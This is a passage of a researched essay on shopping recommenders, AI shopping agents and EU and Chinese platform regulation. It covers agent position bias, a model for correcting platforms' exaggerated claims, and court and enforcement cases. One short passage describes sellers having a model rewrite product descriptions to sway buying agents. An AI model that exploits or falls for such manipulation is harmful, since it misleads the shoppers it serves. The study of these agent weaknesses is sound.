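If a $40 mat were given the label, its price could rise to about $95 and it would still be as likely to sell as before. A store that loses advertising income because agents avoid ads could regain some influence through its own endorsements.

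Position also affected the agents' choices, in different ways for each model. All three preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to select it, up from 4.5%. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, which also remained when they received a plain text list instead of a page. Human shoppers can save effort by not looking further, but the agents received all eight products at once, so this does not explain their bias.

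The agents also made simple mistakes. When one of eight otherwise identical listings was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Newer models made fewer such errors, so current agents may do better still. But an update can change an agent's preferences without warning. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top one.

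Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share of purchases by 23.6 percentage points.

### An agent that works for the user

The assistants described so far belong to a store or to a company that may sell advertising. An agent could instead work only for the user and compare offers from many stores. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents should have a fiduciary duty to put the user's interests first, as many professional advisers must do for their clients. An agent with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, remove it or decline to answer.

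Loyalty alone is not enough, because the agent has to rely on what the stores tell it. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, model this problem. Each time the user wants something, every platform offers one item with a true value to the user between 0 and 1. Platforms can't change the items, but they can exaggerate:

claimed value = true value + λ × (1 − true value)

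A platform with λ = 0 describes its items honestly, and one with λ = 1 describes every item as perfect. The agent usually picks the highest-scoring offer, with some randomness. It learns an item's true value only after the user has consumed it.

Suppose the user's usual platform offers an item worth 0.7, and two others offer items worth 0.9 and 0.2. If all the platforms report these values honestly, the user gets about 0.88 on average, given the amount of randomness that Zheng and colleagues use in most of their simulations. But if the agent believes whatever it reads, no platform gains by claiming less than 1 while its rivals claim 1. When all three claim 1, the agent can only choose at random, and the user gets an average of 0.6, which is worse than staying with the usual platform.

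The remedy is to keep a record of each platform's exaggeration and subtract it from future claims. After each purchase, the agent updates the record for the platform it bought from:

new correction = old correction + η × (claimed value − true value − old correction)

With η at 0.2, a platform that claims 1 for an item worth 0.7 gets a correction of 0.06 after one purchase and 0.108 after two. The correction gradually approaches 0.3, which brings the platform's score down to the true 0.7. The agent therefore doesn't need honest platforms, only ones that exaggerate by a steady amount. Zheng and colleagues prove a guarantee:

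average gain over the usual platform ≥ G − (n × K) ÷ T − δ ÷ (2ν)

G is the gain if all descriptions were accurate, n is the number of platforms and T is the number of purchases. K measures how much the agent has to learn about each platform, δ is the largest variation in any platform's exaggeration, and ν is the randomness in the agent's choices. In the example, G is about 0.176, ν is 0.1 and K is about 13.4. If exaggeration never varies, the user is sure to benefit on average after about 230 purchases. If it varies by up to 0.02, the number rises to about 530. At 0.04, there is no guarantee, because the last term (0.2) is larger than G.

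These numbers are pessimistic because the guarantee has to hold for any platform behavior within the limits. In one of the simulations, users clearly benefited after 128 purchases, although the formula guaranteed this only after 1,465. But learning about each platform separately is still necessary. Suppose a user's usual platform is worth 0.6, a new one is worth 1, and 18 others are worthless, and all 20 claim to be perfect. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with their method, the user's first ten purchases will have an average value of at most 0.16.

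In the main simulation, platforms learned how much to exaggerate. Without the records, users did worse on average than with their usual platform, whether the market had 2 platforms or 32. With the records and 16 platforms, users gained 0.048 on average after 4,096 purchases, but about a third still lost.

A second simulation used musical instruments from Amazon's catalogue, divided among invented platforms. The records again helped, but the average value was still slightly lower than on the usual platform, though the difference could be due to chance. The best item across 16 platforms was only 0.039 better than the usual platform's, and the agent lost more value than that through randomness in its choices. Comparing platforms is therefore most useful when they differ a lot and the agent reliably picks the better offer.

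The model assumes that the agent learns exactly what each purchase was worth, but a real agent would have only partial evidence, such as returns. On the other hand, each agent in the model learns only from its own user. Real agents could share their records or read independent reviews, which would probably help them learn much faster.

### Whether stores may keep agents out

A shopping agent can compare only the stores that allow it access. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon argued that such agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision to exclude them. Perplexity replied that an agent acting on a customer's instructions should have the same access as the customer.

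Stores have some good reasons to restrict outside shopping agents. An agent that misreads a page may order the wrong item, and the store then has to handle the return. A hijacked agent could misuse a customer's account. But these concerns justify rules on identification and security more easily than a complete ban. Stores also have a commercial reason to exclude agents, because an agent that goes straight to one product skips the suggestions for others and may skip the ads. If a large store admits only its own assistant, its customers can still compare prices elsewhere, but they have to do it themselves.

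## Changing the objective by design and by law

An agent that works for the user doesn't change the store's recommender, but the company can, for example by choosing a different training label or giving weight to the user's benefit in the ranking score. Instead of setting the objective, lawmakers mostly require companies to explain their rankings and offer alternatives, and they ban certain practices.

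### Labels that wait for the outcome

A store can wait a few weeks and count a purchase as a success only if the buyer keeps the product. If half the buyers of the handsome but thin mat return it, that mat has 7 successes per 100 visitors instead of 14. The plain mat has 10 if all its buyers keep it, so a model trained on kept purchases ranks the plain mat first. The two torch apps from the Google Play example also change places, because four people kept the second app and only one kept the first.

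Labels that arrive later, such as retention and returns, also have weaknesses. A game can have high retention because people play it compulsively. A company that judges its staff by the return rate may find it easier to make returns difficult than to improve its recommendations. Later labels are also not yet available for new products. A company can instead train a model on purchases and keep it only if it also does well on returns. Wayfair's two-year experiment shows that a large store can measure such later outcomes.

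Platforms can use surveys to ask users directly about their satisfaction. YouTube asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, as its engineering vice-president Cristos Goodrow wrote in a 2021 company blog post. It counts their watch time as "valued" only if they give four or five stars. It uses a model to predict the ratings of the many viewers who don't answer.

A store that copied this would have to account for differences in who replies. Suppose 800 of 1,000 buyers like a kettle and 200 don't. If 2% of the satisfied buyers and 10% of the dissatisfied ones reply, the store gets 16 good ratings and 20 bad ones, so a kettle that satisfies 80% of its buyers appears to satisfy only 44%. The store can still use such ratings to compare kettles if satisfied buyers reply at similar rates for each kettle, and dissatisfied buyers do too.

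### A weight for the user

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), by researchers at universities and at companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, asks how recommenders can serve the values of the people who use them. The problems it leaves open include how to optimise for long-term outcomes and how to learn from something other than behaviour. One way to bring users' interests into a store's ranking is to give them an explicit weight:

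ranking score = p × (m + w × s)

Here p is the probability of a purchase and m is the store's margin, as before, while s is the buyer's expected surplus and w is the weight the store gives it. In the earlier example, item A had a probability of 0.05, a margin of $4 and a surplus of $6, while item B had 0.04, $8 and $3. When w is zero, B ranks first, with a score of 0.32 to A's 0.20. A overtakes B once w exceeds two-thirds, meaning that the store values a dollar gained by the buyer at more than about 67 cents of its own margin.

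Someone at the company still has to choose w, and the store has to estimate s. If w is 1, A leads B by 0.50 to 0.44. But a store working from purchase records could easily overestimate B's surplus by more than $1.50, which would rank B first again.

Uğurel and Yabe's first rule needs less information. It allows a recommendation only if the user will probably gain from it. The company sets a threshold for the probability of a gain, and if an item falls short, the system suggests something safer or nothing. A 50% threshold would allow an item that benefits 60 of every 100 buyers. But if those 60 gain $2 each and the other 40 lose $10 each, buyers lose $2.80 on average. An 80% threshold would block this item, along with some that most people would have been glad to buy.

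### Controls that users have to find

A "not interested" button lets users correct a recommender without anyone else deciding what is good for them, but it may have little effect. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested YouTube's controls with data from more than 20,000 volunteers. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, compared with only 11% for the "not interested" button.

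Companies rarely publish how many people use such controls, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists designing controls that people will use as an unsolved problem. Even a popular control changes only the model's information about the user. A shopper who hides one slot-machine game may soon see another, because the model still recommends whatever the shopper is most likely to install.

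### Reminders to sleep that kept people awake

A well-meant change can fail if the underlying objective stays the same. This happened with the temporary campaign for a social good mentioned earlier, which one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022 to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

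The platform ranks videos by combining predictions of what a user will do, such as how long they will watch and whether they will share the video. The company sets the weights according to its business goals. For a random 10% of users, it added a small bonus, b, to the score of the reminder clips between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = predicted response + b

The bonus ended once a reminder appeared in the user's feed, so it could change at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives each day.

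*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* compares 100,000 users in the campaign group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign, the group with the bonus had 14.75% higher late-night use and 2.18% higher total use. The difference in total use faded after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

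The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. When these people watched the reminders, the recommender raised its estimate of their interest and adjusted their feeds. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the campaign group's recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the other group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had appealed to fans of celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

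The random assignment makes it fairly certain that the campaign caused the increase. How it did so is less certain, because the researchers used changes in the feeds to infer what the recommender had learned. The clips may also have worked as advertisements for celebrity entertainment, although that would not easily explain why the recommendations changed so widely.

The paper also estimates that seeing a reminder raised late-night use by 93% among people who saw one because of the bonus. That increase is relative to an average that includes the third of users who never opened the app at night. Leaving those users out lowers the estimate to about 60%, which is still surprisingly large for one short clip.

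The platform could have kept responses to the reminders out of its training data, or shown the reminders outside the feed. Either would probably have prevented this failure, but the recommender would still have been optimized to keep people watching at 3 a.m. To change that, the company would have had to stop counting late-night viewing as a success. A store could make the same mistake with a message about how much a shopper has spent this month. If its model still learned only from purchases, it could learn which products people buy in spite of the message.

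### What EU platforms have to disclose

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small companies, to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why. The rule covers marketplaces and app stores, but not a shop that sells only its own goods, and probably not suggestions in the Windows Start menu, since neither is a service for publishing other people's listings.

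Such a list would not reveal the kind of profit test that The Wall Street Journal's sources described at Amazon. Under Article 40, however, regulators can ask a very large platform to explain how it tests its algorithms, so they could find out what results a change must produce before the company keeps it.

Another EU rule, which took effect in May 2022, bans search results that hide that someone paid for a higher position. It also covers indirect payment, so if a hotel agrees to raise its commission from 15% to 20% for a better position, the booking site has to disclose this. The ban does not apply if a store puts high-margin products first without any seller paying for it, but the store may still have to mention margin as one of its main ranking parameters.

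### Amazon and the option without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires some online services to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. It applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large.

The Commission designated Amazon's store in April 2023. Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, or at least to exempt it from Article 38 and from a duty to publish a database of its advertisements. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), Amazon argued that marketplaces do not cause the "systemic" risks that the law addresses.

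Amazon also asked the court to suspend both duties until it ruled on the case. *Amazon's Interim Relief to Suspend Obligations on Online Advertising Transparency* (Wolters Kluwer) explains that in September 2023 the court suspended the duty about advertisements but not Article 38. Amazon could show only a financial loss from Article 38, and the court's president found it too small to endanger the company. The president also suggested that platforms could tell users about the benefits of personalised recommendations and the risks of opting out. EU Law Analysis (2023) warned that this could lead to pop-ups that persuade people to keep profiling on.

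The court dismissed Amazon's whole case on 19 November 2025. It accepted that Article 38 may restrict how a marketplace presents products, but found that the aim of protecting consumers justified the restriction (Court of Justice of the European Union, *DSA*, press release, 2025). This was the court's second such ruling, after one on the fashion retailer Zalando that September (King and Van Standen, *Amazon v Commission*, 2025). Amazon told RTÉ that it intended to appeal.

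The option removes personal data from the ranking, but the objective can stay the same. A store can estimate how likely an average shopper is to buy items A and B, multiply each probability by the item's margin, and still put B first. It can also keep selling the top positions.

### Enforcement against marketplaces

The Commission's cases against marketplaces have focused more on illegal goods than on recommendations. In June 2025, AliExpress made binding commitments that included more transparency about its advertising and recommender systems. On the same day, the Commission provisionally found that the company had done too little about illegal products. In February 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of Shein that covers illegal products, what the company discloses about its recommender systems, and the points and rewards it gives people for using the app.

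Temu's case has gone further. The Commission fined the company €200 million in May 2026 for not properly assessing how illegal products could harm its customers, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026). Temu then had to propose a plan, which the Commission accepted on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that the company must examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods and whether sellers use its features to promote them. A model that learns from clicks and purchases could easily spread such goods, because it treats an unsafe toy that sells well as a good recommendation.

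On 17 November, the Commission provisionally found that Temu had also failed to reduce the risk of illegal products. It said Temu required test reports for only a very small share of products and often did not check them, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026).

National authorities acted separately under consumer law. According to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (26 November 2026), Temu has promised to stop telling shoppers that products are "almost sold out" and to stop making them play games such as "spin the wheel" before they can enter the shop. These promises remove pressure around the suggestions, but if Temu still judges its pages by sales, its A/B tests will favour any new form of pressure that works as well as the old ones. Temu has also promised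 that future designs will respect the commitments, so authorities can act if the same practices return in another form.

### The ban on self-preferencing

Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act bans gatekeepers from favouring their own products and services in rankings, and requires their ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. In March 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Google Search had broken this rule by favouring Google's own services, such as shopping and hotel booking.

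Apple challenged its designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and iOS, but the General Court upheld it on 8 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Apple is therefore legally required not to favour its own apps in the EU, whereas in Britain it has so far given only voluntary commitments.

The ban on self-preferencing rules out one motive for ranking a product higher. In the earlier example of two packs of batteries, a rival's fees made its pack 30 cents more profitable for the store than the store's own. A store that put the rival's pack first for that reason would not be favouring its own product, even if its own pack suited the shopper better. The requirement for fair conditions might still protect other sellers who pay lower fees.

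### China's rules

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, require companies to explain the basic principles and purpose of their algorithms. Companies must also offer either recommendations that ignore a user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Unlike Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, this requirement covers smaller platforms too. Users can delete the tags the software has given them, and stores may not charge people unreasonably different prices because of their shopping habits.

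Article 8 comes closer to regulating the objective itself, because it bans models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. A European regulator would have to reach a similar result through the general duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce risks. The Commission has tried this with TikTok. In February 2026 it provisionally found that the platform's endless scrolling and highly personalised recommendations breached the Digital Services Act.

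Chinese companies also have to register algorithms that can influence public opinion. In August 2022, the country's internet regulator published short descriptions of the first 30, from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. In November 2024, it began a campaign and told platforms to look for problems such as repetitive feeds and unfair price differences. The maximum fine in the 2022 rules is 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, so a large company has more to fear from an order to change or suspend a service.

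The rules had been in force for about two months when the sleep-reminder experiment began. The platform's ranking still rewarded videos for keeping people watching. A ban on causing addiction is hard to apply to such a system because the regulator has to decide when successful recommendations become addictive.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would apply to every business that sells to consumers, not only platforms. It would ban manipulative interfaces in general, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply a year after the final law enters into force.

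Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily use. Companies would mostly have to let users switch them off. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also treats continued use of a service as a commercial decision. A practice that keeps someone scrolling through a shopping app could therefore be unfair even if they buy nothing.

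The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default. It rejected the idea partly because of the disruption to businesses and consumers' experience, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights group EDRi, fears a repeat of cookie banners, which offer a choice in such a tiresome way that people blame the law. Of the respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to stay off until the user turned them on. Respondents were not a random sample, so the figure for the whole population may differ.

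The Commission estimates that the law would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time. The continuing cost to companies would be €678 million a year, according to a Chinese newspaper article credited to 张 (2026), *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*. The same article puts consumers' financial losses at €88.4 billion from 2025 to 2035, or €8–9 billion a year. More than a third of the yearly benefit therefore seems to be the value of saved time, which depends on how much of people's time on these services counts as wasted.

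A shopper who switches off autoplay or endless scrolling may find it easier to stop, but the company can still rank the remaining suggestions to increase sales or viewing time.

### Does disclosure change anything?

Few shoppers read explanations of ranking parameters, and those who notice a disclosure may not act on it. In the experiment with ebooks, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on what people chose. A company can even benefit from disclosure if it treats the user's silence as consent.

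Supporters of disclosure can reply that people other than shoppers also read it. Sellers can compare a platform's explanation with where their products appear, and researchers can test it. A published explanation also gives regulators a statement they can hold the platform to. The FTC's case over Amazon's advertising auction depends largely on what the company had told advertisers about prices. Disclosure is therefore more useful when outsiders can check it. The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to some data.

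### Who decides what is good for a user?

One objection to rules and ranking scores that aim at welfare is that someone else will decide what people ought to want. The think tank ITIF (2026) calls "addictive design" a made-up category and argues that the Commission "conflates addiction with attention and engagement". It says there is no clinical evidence that these design features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television.

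ITIF has a point about the definition. A novel that keeps someone up until 3 a.m. may have been worth it, and neither the length of a visit nor the hour shows whether the time was well spent. But people can regret how they spent their time or money without having a medical disorder, as in the example of the party guest and the bowl of chips. A company that ranks by clicks has also decided what counts as success without asking its users.

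The least paternalistic remedies take the user's own judgement as the standard. A store can ask buyers a month later whether they would buy the same thing again, or let them set a spending limit in advance and keep to it. The answers will be incomplete, and the company may be tempted to influence them, but they add information that purchases lack. Even a rough measure may show that buyers prefer the plain mat to the thin one.

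### The cost of losing personalisation

Less personal data can make recommendations worse for the people privacy rules are meant to help. In the Wayfair simulation, price-sensitive shoppers lost the most when browsing histories were shortened.

European and Chinese law mostly lets users choose between keeping personalised suggestions and accepting worse ones for more privacy, instead of imposing the loss on everyone. But the platform controls how good the alternative is. If it offers only a list of bestsellers, users who choose privacy give up more than necessary.

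A store could offer shoppers something better than a bestseller list without building a profile of their past behaviour. It could use the current search, ask for a size or a maximum price, and show what other people bought with the product on the page. The store could A/B test this version against both the bestseller list and the personalised ranking, counting returns as well as sales.
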